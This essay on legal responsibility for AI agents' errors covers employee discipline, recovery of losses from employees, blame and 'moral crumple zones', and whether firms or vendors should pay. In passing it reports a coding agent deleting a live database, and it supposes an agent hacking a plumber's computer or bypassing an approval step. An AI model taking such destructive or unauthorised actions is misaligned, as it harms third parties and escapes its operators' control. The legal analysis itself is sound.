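Very few published rulings deal with dismissal for an AI agent's error. Employers do dismiss people for such errors, as Goldberg Segalla did with the partner who cited a case invented by ChatGPT, but these dismissals seldom lead to a public judgment. The closest decisions from 2025 and 2026 concern confidential information.

The Oregon Employment Appeals Board's *Employment Appeals Board Decision 2026-EAB-0216* (2026) dealt with the former president of an engineering firm, who had uploaded at least 39 of its files to a chatbot. He conceded that two were possibly proprietary and had "slipped through". The firm had no policy on AI, but it had a confidentiality policy, which he understood to cover proprietary documents. The board still held that, without a specific policy on what its president could share with a chatbot for work, the firm had not shown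 a wilful or wantonly negligent violation.

The employee still lost his claim for unemployment benefits because the board found that the firm had discharged him for misconduct. The case included evidence that he had used a chatbot to write a proposal for his own company to replace the firm on a project. The ruling decided only whether he could receive benefits, and Oregon's standard for misconduct is stricter than an ordinary test of carelessness. Even so, the ruling is good evidence that a general confidentiality clause may not be enough.

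Duncan Cotterill's *AI use in Disciplinary Processes* describes *QTR v BXD* (2025), a New Zealand dispute that arose during a disciplinary process. The employer alleged that an employee had put confidential company information into an AI tool to prepare responses to other allegations. Business Canterbury's *Employee breaches confidentiality by using GenAI*, apparently about the same case, reports that the Employment Relations Authority found a breach and ordered the employee not to repeat it. The employee's document also relied on invented legal cases.

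Uploading confidential documents to a public AI service can breach several duties under Australian law, but how serious the breach is depends on the circumstances (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). Two cases with no apparent AI use show how much outcomes can differ. Australia's Fair Work Commission upheld the dismissal of Vickie McKenney for a serious but "non-malicious" breach of her employer's privacy policies (Tse, 2026, *Employee responsible for 'non-malicious' data breach loses unfair dismissal case*). A US arbitrator found dismissal disproportionate to the negligence of a worker who left a fuel nozzle running and spilled about 40 gallons of diesel (Areheart, 2023, *Labor Arbitration Decision, Firestone Building Prods. Co*).

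Employers also have to be careful how they collect evidence. Law & More's *Login monitoring and summary dismissal* reports that on July 7, 2026, a court in The Hague set aside a summary dismissal based on covert analysis of an employee's login data. The employer had no adequate basis under the GDPR and had not used the least intrusive means. Monitoring can be lawful if the employer has a concrete reason and has told staff in advance.

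The insurer promised its reviewers that managers would use approval times only as team totals for planning, so it can't quietly search those logs for someone to blame. It should agree with staff representatives beforehand that, after a specific error, an investigator may open the record of the file involved and any other records needed to explain the error.

An employer that disciplines someone for trusting AI should not rely on unchecked AI output in the dismissal letter. DAC Beachcroft warns that a tribunal may compare the employer's prompt, the AI's response and the evidence. Parsons Behle & Latimer's *It wasn't me, it was ChatGPT doesn't fly as an NLRA violation* describes a US case in which the company Autofit had written that an employee "shared pay details with colleagues", which is not a lawful reason to fire anyone. Autofit's witness testified that ChatGPT had written the sentence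 without any input from the company, but this excuse failed.

### Who bears the loss between firm and employee

English law in principle allows an employer that has compensated an outsider to recover the money from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into a colleague, who was also his father. The employer was vicariously liable. Its insurer paid the damages, then sued the driver in the employer's name. The House of Lords held by three to two that the driver had broken an implied promise to take reasonable care and had to reimburse the employer. It refused to imply a promise by the employer to indemnify him.

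In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords held that an employee who does their job carelessly can be liable to their employer for the resulting loss. The decision was unpopular, and employers' liability insurers agreed not to use it against employees unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct, but the rule is still law. In *Janata Bank v Ahmed* (1981), the Court of Appeal held a bank manager liable for more than £34,000 because he had lent money without proper checks. An employee who approves an AI agent's payments without reading them is doing something similar. Even if the employee is liable, the employer generally can't deduct the money from wages unless the contract allows it or the employee has already agreed in writing.

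Germany's labour courts divide the loss between employer and employee according to the employee's degree of fault. An employee pays nothing for slight negligence, a share for ordinary negligence and normally the whole loss for gross negligence or intent. For gross negligence, a court can reduce the amount if it is far out of proportion to the employee's pay. The courts also consider how risky the work was, whether the employer could have insured against the loss and how the employer organised the work. The employer has to prove that the employee was at fault.

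If the handler's approval of the false wiring statement cost the insurer €90,000, the handler would owe nothing if a court found slight negligence. If the court found ordinary negligence and set the handler's share at 10%, the handler would owe €9,000. The handler could argue strongly for a smaller share because they had only 72 seconds for each draft. If the lodger sued the handler directly, the insurer would have to cover anything above the handler's share under the same scale.

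California starts from the opposite position to *Lister*. Labor Code section 2802 requires employers to indemnify employees for necessary expenses and losses they incur as a direct consequence of doing their jobs or obeying instructions. If the lodger sued the handler over a letter approved in the normal course of work, the insurer would generally have to pay for the handler's defence and any damages. Employees cannot waive this right. Those who obey unlawful instructions are also covered, unless they believed at the time that the instructions were unlawful.

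That protection has limits, because section 2865 makes an employee liable to the employer for a "culpable degree of negligence". But California's wage rules let an employer deduct losses from wages only if they result from the employee's dishonesty, wilful acts or gross negligence.

The German approach suits work with agents best. An agent can repeat one mistake across thousands of files, so the loss may bear no relation to how carefully a handler worked on any one file or how much the handler earns. English employers can get close to the German approach by promising in their AI policy not to recover losses from staff who made an honest mistake.

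### Blame and the person with least control

IBM (2026) surveyed 8,800 full-time employees in 28 countries between April and June 2026, and 43% said they get the blame when something goes wrong with AI. In a separate survey of 1,500 heads of human resources, 41% thought employees might not feel safe challenging or overriding AI output.

Where the head of HR at least shared responsibility for choosing which decisions stay with people, 76% of employees felt safe questioning or overriding AI, compared with 43% where HR only gave advice. IBM's announcement gives no similar breakdown for blame and does not explain how the company matched employees with HR chiefs from a different survey. The link is only a correlation, reported by a company that sells AI, and firms that involve HR may simply have better managers. Some of the 43% who reported taking the blame may have deserved it.

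In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish explains why blame might land on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly take the moral and legal blame for its failure, even if the operator had little control. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

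One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the plane. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors, but Elish draws attention to the automation, which had left them little practice in flying by hand and then suddenly gave them control with confusing information. A claims handler is in a similar position when their name is on the letter but they did not choose the agent, the document collection or the speed of the queue.

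Case studies like this can't show how often it happens. The idea can also excuse too much, because someone must remain answerable. If "the AI did it" were always a good defence, handlers would have little reason to read drafts, and customers would have nobody to explain or reverse a decision. Managers can misuse the excuse too, as Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* argues, although in the underlying experiment by Wiles and colleagues, only some managers shifted responsibility to the AI, and only modestly.

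A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 supports both arguments. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she was crossing the road. US investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers and its failure to deal with their predictable loss of attention. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Elish's argument does not excuse Vasquez, who failed in a real duty, but it does explain why prosecuting only the driver was wrong.

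Someone who is answerable for an error has to explain it and put it right, so they need the power to do so. Blaming them also requires a personal failing. Keller is answerable for every wrong refusal because she can stop the agent, even if neither she nor the handler deserves a warning. In a study of 1,000 executives, seven in ten reported unclear decision rights and accountability (IBM Institute for Business Value). Such firms can easily blame whoever is named last in the log.

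### Two handlers at the insurer

In December 2026, before the insurer changes the workload, Lena Fischer reviews 400 AI drafts a day. Her only instruction is to "review all AI output", and nobody has taught her to look for outdated wording. She approves a draft refusing a €20,000 claim for a storm-damaged roof, but the agent has used last year's policy. A family lives under a tarpaulin for six weeks. The insurer pays the claim and another €3,000 for the delay.

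Fischer should not receive a warning. The rule did not specify which document to open, and she could not have read it in 72 seconds. The head of claims, who knew the error rate and set the workload, has more to explain. The insurer should bear the €3,000 loss, since it chose to save the reviewers' time that might have prevented it. The decision would be different if Fischer had noticed the old date and approved the letter anyway.

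In March 2027, Daniel Price works under the new arrangement. He has completed the training, knows that he must read the wording and every supporting document, and can pause the queue. A customer complains about being wrongly refused €200. The insurer opens the record of that file, as its agreement with staff allows, and finds that Price approved the letter after 20 seconds without opening the plumber's invoice, at a time when the queue was almost empty. He typed "all documents checked" as the reason.

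Before deciding anything, the insurer should show Price the record and hear his explanation. The log may be wrong, or a manager may have told him to finish before lunch. The insurer should also find out whether his colleagues do the same and whether managers have tolerated it. If none of this explains what he did, a written warning is fair even though the loss was only a hundredth of the roof claim, because he could have done the check and falsely recorded that he had. Dismissal would be hard to justify for a first offence over €200. If Price did it again after the warning, the insurer would have much stronger grounds to dismiss him.

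## Whether the user, the firm or the vendor should bear responsibility

The wrongly refused roof claim cost the insurer an extra €3,000. Lena Fischer, who approved the refusal, should not pay that, because she had only 72 seconds to read the draft. Whether her employer should bear all of it is less clear, since the vendor's software had retrieved last year's policy. The vendor probably owes nothing under its contract, but legislators could change that, and several members of the US Congress want to.

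### Five tests

Most arguments about responsibility use one or more of five tests. The first is who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, since holding that party liable should reduce harm. The second is who can pay, because a victim who wins against someone with no money gets nothing. The third is who profits from the activity, since it seems fair that they bear its losses. The fourth is who had control, since it seems unfair to hold people liable for what they couldn't control. The fifth is whether victims can prove the facts a rule depends on, since the rule achieves little if they can't.

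| Test | User | Firm (the employer) | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap prevention | Errors visible in the file | Excessive permissions, rushed reviews | Defects in the software |
| Ability to pay | Rarely | Usually, often through insurance | If it is large |
| Profit | Wages | Saved staff time | Fees from every customer |
| Control | Approving or rejecting a draft | Access, workload, choice of tool | Design and updates |
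| Proof of fault | Easy, from the log | Possible, from the firm's records | Hard without access to the software |

Ease of proof is the criterion most likely to mislead, because a single log entry can be enough to prove that a handler approved a bad letter, while the evidence against the vendor is in code and test results that the customer never sees. Profit is a weak guide because all three parties gain from the agent, and customers may gain too, through lower premiums. The ability to prevent harm and the ability to pay for it deserve the most weight, since they affect how much harm occurs and whether anyone compensates the victims.

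### The cheapest way to prevent three faults

The prevention test comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whose *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. If the party that could avoid a loss most cheaply has to pay for it, that party has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

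The table applies this test to three faults in the insurer's claims agent. The figures are invented.

| Fault | Cheapest precaution | Alternative | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model defect that affects 500 customers | The vendor fixes it once for €200,000 | Each customer guards against it for €20,000 | Vendor |
| Permission to delete files, which the agent doesn't need | The firm removes it for €500 | The vendor inspects every customer's settings | Firm |
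| The wrong year on a policy wording in the file | The user looks for two minutes | A second employee opens the file and does the same | User |

Suppose a vendor can repair a defect in its tool for €200,000, or €400 for each of its 500 customers. Separate safeguards would cost each customer €20,000, or €10 million in total. The defect causes expected losses of €2,000 per customer, or €1 million in total. If the customers bear those losses, none of them will spend €20,000 to save €2,000, and the defect will remain. If the vendor bears them, it will spend €200,000 to save €1 million. Who should bear the losses depends on the number of customers. If the vendor had built the tool for only three insurers, the repair would still cost €200,000, but their safeguards would cost only €60,000 in total.

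The agent's permission to delete files is a reason to hold the firm responsible. If there is a 1% chance each year that the agent deletes files worth €300,000, the expected annual loss is €3,000, six times the cost of removing the permission. The vendor doesn't know which permissions each insurer needs, and a handler usually can't change them.

It seems the user should bear responsibility for the wrong year. Checking a draft takes two minutes. If 4% of drafts contain such an error, the user has to check 25 drafts on average to find one, which takes 50 minutes. At €40 an hour, that costs about €33, far less than the €500 that an average error costs.

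But the user can take this precaution only if the firm allows two minutes for it, and Fischer had 72 seconds. The precaution costs little for one draft, but about €133,000 a year for 400 drafts a day over 250 working days. If a defect in the vendor's search keeps bringing up the old wordings, having the vendor repair it for €400 per customer is much better value, even though a handler could have caught each error. An employer that investigates one file at a time may never notice this.

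### An employee who cannot pay

Making users pay would often leave victims without full compensation. It would also be a poor way to encourage care. As the economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), someone who can't pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to prevent it.

Suppose opening an electrician's report takes a handler €30 worth of effort and removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of a €90,000 injury. The expected harm is €90, so the check is worthwhile. But a handler with €10,000 in savings can't lose more than that, so their own expected loss is only €10 and the check isn't worth the effort to them.

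Alan Sykes worked out what this means for employers in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984). If employees could pay for any harm they caused, it would matter less whether the law held them or the firm liable, because they would demand higher wages for taking the risk. When they can't pay, victims bear part of the cost of the business. The business then looks more profitable than it is and grows too large, and the firm has less reason to make its staff careful. Vicarious liability puts that cost back on the firm, which can encourage care through training, supervision and pay. This works better if the firm can tell how careful its staff are, as the insurer can by planting errors in its staff's queue.

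An AI agent is an extreme case of the same problem. It has no savings or wages to lose, so holding it liable would leave the victim without compensation.

Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) gives a reason to hold even a careful firm liable. Suppose the agent saves the insurer €4 per decision, but the errors that remain after every reasonable check cost outsiders €6 per decision. If the insurer is liable only for carelessness, it has no reason to stop using the agent, even though outsiders lose more than it saves. Under strict liability, which does not require fault, it would use the agent for fewer claims or not at all. A court could in principle find that using the agent was itself careless, but courts are better at judging whether a firm took enough care in an activity than how much of the activity it should have done.

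Calabresi also suggested that when nobody can tell who the cheapest cost avoider is, the law should hold liable the party that can most easily strike a bargain with whoever that turns out to be. The employer is the obvious candidate, because it has a contract with the user and usually one with the vendor.

### The user's professional judgement

Firms hire lawyers, doctors and experienced claims handlers partly to notice when something is wrong. The user may also be the only person involved who knows the customer's circumstances, and no permission or software update can replace their judgement about an unusual claim. Users who never face consequences for missing an error have little reason to check the agent's work closely.

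Ayres and Balkin (2024) support a version of this duty in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, where they argue, in discussing defamation, that people must take reasonable steps to verify AI output before they publish it. They expect the duty to shrink once users can rely on systems that rarely invent things. Models have improved greatly since then, and this may already be true for some tasks. An employer needs a measured error rate for its own work before it tells staff that they can stop checking.

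The best objection is that a duty to check does not justify making the user pay for the harm. Most users can't afford it, and they seldom choose the tool or the pace, which is why Elish warns against blaming the nearest human. Personal liability could also make users too cautious. A handler who might owe €90,000 for one bad approval would probably reject many correct drafts, and customers with valid claims would wait longer for their money. Users already have a strong reason to be careful because they could lose their job or professional licence. They should pay damages only for deliberate wrongs, such as faking the record of a check they knew mattered.

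### A firm that replaces people with software

Ayres and Balkin compare the people and companies that use AI agents to principals, the legal term for those on whose behalf an agent acts. They mainly argue that nobody should be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. A firm that uses AI to give advice as a fiduciary, for example, would still owe its clients the highest standard of care.

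Without this rule, the insurer could save money by switching to a less accurate agent. Suppose, as an invented example, that handlers get 6% of its 400 daily decisions wrong, an agent would get 8% wrong, and each error costs €500. The handlers' errors would cost €12,000 a day and the agent's €16,000. If the insurer had to pay for the handlers' errors but not the agent's, it would save €12,000 a day by switching, although total losses would rise by €4,000. If it had to pay for both, it would switch only if the agent saved more than €4,000 a day in other costs.

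The essay leaves some doubt about how far this principle goes. A court might judge the agent's work as if a person had done it, and hold the firm liable for any mistake that would have been careless in a human. Or it might consider only whether the firm took reasonable care in choosing, training and supervising the agent. Only the first reading would help the lodger who got an electric shock after everyone had acted carefully. It also fits the essay's principle better, because otherwise a firm could reduce its liability by replacing handlers with software.

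In their essay *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders similarly argue that if firms could blame faulty AI, they would have little incentive to hire human writers, lawyers or doctors, who cost more and leave them liable. They acknowledge that full liability could make some AI lawyers and doctors unprofitable, and they find that outcome acceptable.

A rule that holds firms equally liable for AI and human errors might hinder useful AI less than Schneier and Sanders are willing to accept, because a firm would pay less in damages for an agent that makes fewer and less harmful errors than people. Their position is harsher if firms must pay for every AI error, since a firm usually pays for a human mistake only when someone was careless.

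Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also rejects the idea that an agent can take the blame. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* reports that in September 2026 Ferguson criticised companies for describing agents as if they were people to escape liability for outcomes the companies had caused. Ferguson said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?"

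This works well for a firm that tells its agent to send misleading emails, but less well when an agent does something nobody told it to do, as when PocketOS's coding agent deleted a live database. It also doesn't settle whether the employer or the vendor should pay. Brinsa (2026) concludes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that responsibility will fall on those who designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence, but these may be three different companies. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* has the same difficulty. It attributes agents' actions to their "owners", but most employers only rent their agents.

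The strongest objection to charging the firm is that it can't see or repair the €200,000 defect. Making 500 firms pay for the defect's effects would not by itself remove it.

### Defects that only the vendor can find

The vendor can change the software for every customer at once, and it may learn from one customer's complaint about a problem that others will face. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, relate this to Calabresi's test. Users may struggle to recognise a defect, and even if they do, they may be unable to change how the agent works. This supports treating AI failures as product defects for which the provider is strictly liable.

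The idea also has support in the US government. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for "what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

Providers object that they can't anticipate how customers will use a general-purpose agent, so liability would expose them to risks they can't quantify. Ferguson made a related point in 2024, when he dissented from an FTC order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews. He argued that penalising a developer because others might misuse a multipurpose tool stretched the agency's authority and could discourage innovation. The FTC has since withdrawn the order.

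Charging the vendor for everything would also weaken the firm's incentive to prevent losses. If the vendor had to pay whenever its agent deleted files, the insurer would have little reason to spend €500 on removing the permission. The vendor would also raise its price for all 500 customers, so careful customers would help cover the losses of careless ones.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft federal law, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released the bill as a discussion draft in the week before December 4, 2026, so it is still some way from becoming law. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

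Under such a rule, the car rental firms that lost their bookings in the PocketOS case would probably count as third parties, but PocketOS itself might not, because it was using the agent. Anthropic would be liable because it developed the model, even though PocketOS and its cloud host could have prevented most of the loss at little expense. The Act would therefore work much better if developers could recover a share from others who were careless.

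The word "unintended" will need a definition too. An email that an agent sends by itself is fairly clearly the model's action, but a false sentence in a letter that a handler approved could count as the model's action, the handler's or both.

The CLAIM Act, a proposal from Representative Lori Trahan, would help outsiders harmed by AI to sue its developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that it would apply even to developers that had taken reasonable care. Stanciuc also describes a narrower bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, which would cover only developers that do not reasonably restrict their models' ability to hack.

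The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability for the developers of the most powerful models, but only for catastrophes such as the death of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. Few employers could compensate the victims of such an event, which is a good reason to treat it differently. The proposal would not cover smaller harms, such as an insurer wrongly refusing to repair a family's roof.

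### How to share the loss

Since each of the three faults points to a different party, the law could give all three parties duties. Kolt argues that incentives and enforcement, which help to control human agents, may not work on AI agents, and that liability will need new technical and legal infrastructure. If that is right, the law has to influence the user, the firm and the vendor, each of whom controls a different part of the agent. This supports shared liability but doesn't determine how to divide it.

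Gabison and Xian separate the firm's duty to select an agent carefully from its duty to supervise it. If the agent passes work to other agents, the firm's responsibility for the choice of those agents more likely falls under supervision, because no person selected them. A draft Senate bill, the Trump America AI Act, would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

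Sharing liability can leave each party with too little reason to prevent harm. The defect described earlier causes €1 million of expected harm and costs €200,000 to repair. If courts routinely assign 15% of such losses to the vendor, it expects to pay €150,000 for leaving the defect in place, which is €50,000 less than the repair. Courts can avoid this by holding a party that skipped a worthwhile precaution liable for all the harm the precaution would have prevented, but that requires evidence of what each precaution would have achieved.

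A victim could wait years while the employer and the vendor blame each other. The best solution is for the employer to pay the victim first, then recover from the vendor any loss caused by a defect in the agent. The employer should pay first because it decided to use the agent, can usually insure itself and is a party the victim can identify. English law already allows something like this when both are liable for the same damage. The new rule would make the employer pay for an agent's mistake that would have been careless in a human, even if no person was at fault.

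This would make careful employers pay for some errors they could not have prevented. But otherwise the loss would stay with a customer or lodger, who had even less control over the agent.

### As agents become more autonomous

When an agent decides a claim and sends the letter itself, the user has no chance to do a two-minute check first, which removes most of the reason to hold the user responsible. The firm still controls what the agent can access, and the vendor still controls how it works.

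Gabison and Xian think that agents become more like services than products as their autonomy grows, so negligence combined with vicarious liability may suit them better than strict product liability. That would put more weight on the firm's supervision. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, by contrast, thinks that greater autonomy makes the developer more likely to be liable. Who chose the agent's degree of autonomy is a better guide to responsibility than the degree itself. If the insurer switched off an approval step to save time, it should be responsible for the letters that nobody read. If the agent bypassed an approval step that the vendor had promised would work, the vendor should bear the loss.

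Autonomy creates a different problem for laws that depend on intention. Suppose the insurer's agent can't find a plumber's invoice and breaks into the plumber's computer to get it, though nobody at the insurer or the vendor wanted it to. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the main US hacking statute applies to people who gain access intentionally (Zweifel-Keegan). Another law professor, Gabriel Weil, warned that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc). *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) also finds no clear answer in existing law.

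Ayres and Balkin would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and would hold the people behind it to a standard of reasonable care. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an agent's conduct as intentional. They think this does not require treating the agent as a legal person. Both approaches would help the plumber win compensation, but the court would still have to decide whether the insurer or the vendor is responsible. Both are harder to justify in criminal law, where a careful employer could be punished for something it neither wanted nor expected.

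Making the agent a legal person would not solve this. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that corporations and other non-human legal persons have always acted through people whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. An agent with legal personality but no money would be another defendant that can't pay. The insurer's practice of naming an owner for each agent is more useful, because it gives a court somebody to question.

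### Contracts between unequal parties

Whatever rule the law adopts, the firm and the vendor can change its effect by agreement. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, parties would agree on the cheapest solution regardless of who the law first made bear the loss. If the law made the 500 firms bear the losses from the vendor's defect, each would pay €400 towards a repair that saves it €2,000. If it made the vendor bear the losses from excessive permissions, the vendor could require customers to remove those permissions or pay for the consequences. Gabison and Xian add that legislators and courts must first make clear who is liable, because the parties can't sensibly trade a risk that neither knows it has.

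In practice, bargaining may fail because the 500 firms don't know about the defect or each other, or because each waits for the rest to pay for the repair. One very large customer could pay for the repair alone if the defect cost it more than €200,000. A contract between the firm and the vendor shouldn't reduce what outsiders such as the lodger can recover, because they have no part in the bargain.

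A nine-person accountancy firm that pays €6,000 a year for an agent usually has to accept the vendor's terms, including a cap on liability. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that have little ability to test or repair the model. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, but its complaint fairly describes a firm that can't inspect the software or negotiate the cap. Its model law would void contracts that force others to indemnify a frontier developer.

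Small firms need a different protection against everyday errors. A law could, for example, stop a vendor from relying on its liability cap against a small customer if it knew about a defect and neither repaired nor disclosed it. The vendor would probably pass on the cost of repairs, but the customer would be better off paying €400 than facing expected losses of €2,000. Large customers could still accept a cap in return for a lower price.

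Sometimes the vendor is the weaker party. Suppose a large hospital buys a tool for prioritising patients from a start-up with 20 employees. If a defect injures many patients, their claims could bankrupt the start-up, and most would go unpaid if it were solely liable. By Shavell's argument, the start-up would also have too little reason to prevent losses larger than its assets. The hospital should therefore pay the patients and bear the risk that the start-up can't reimburse it.
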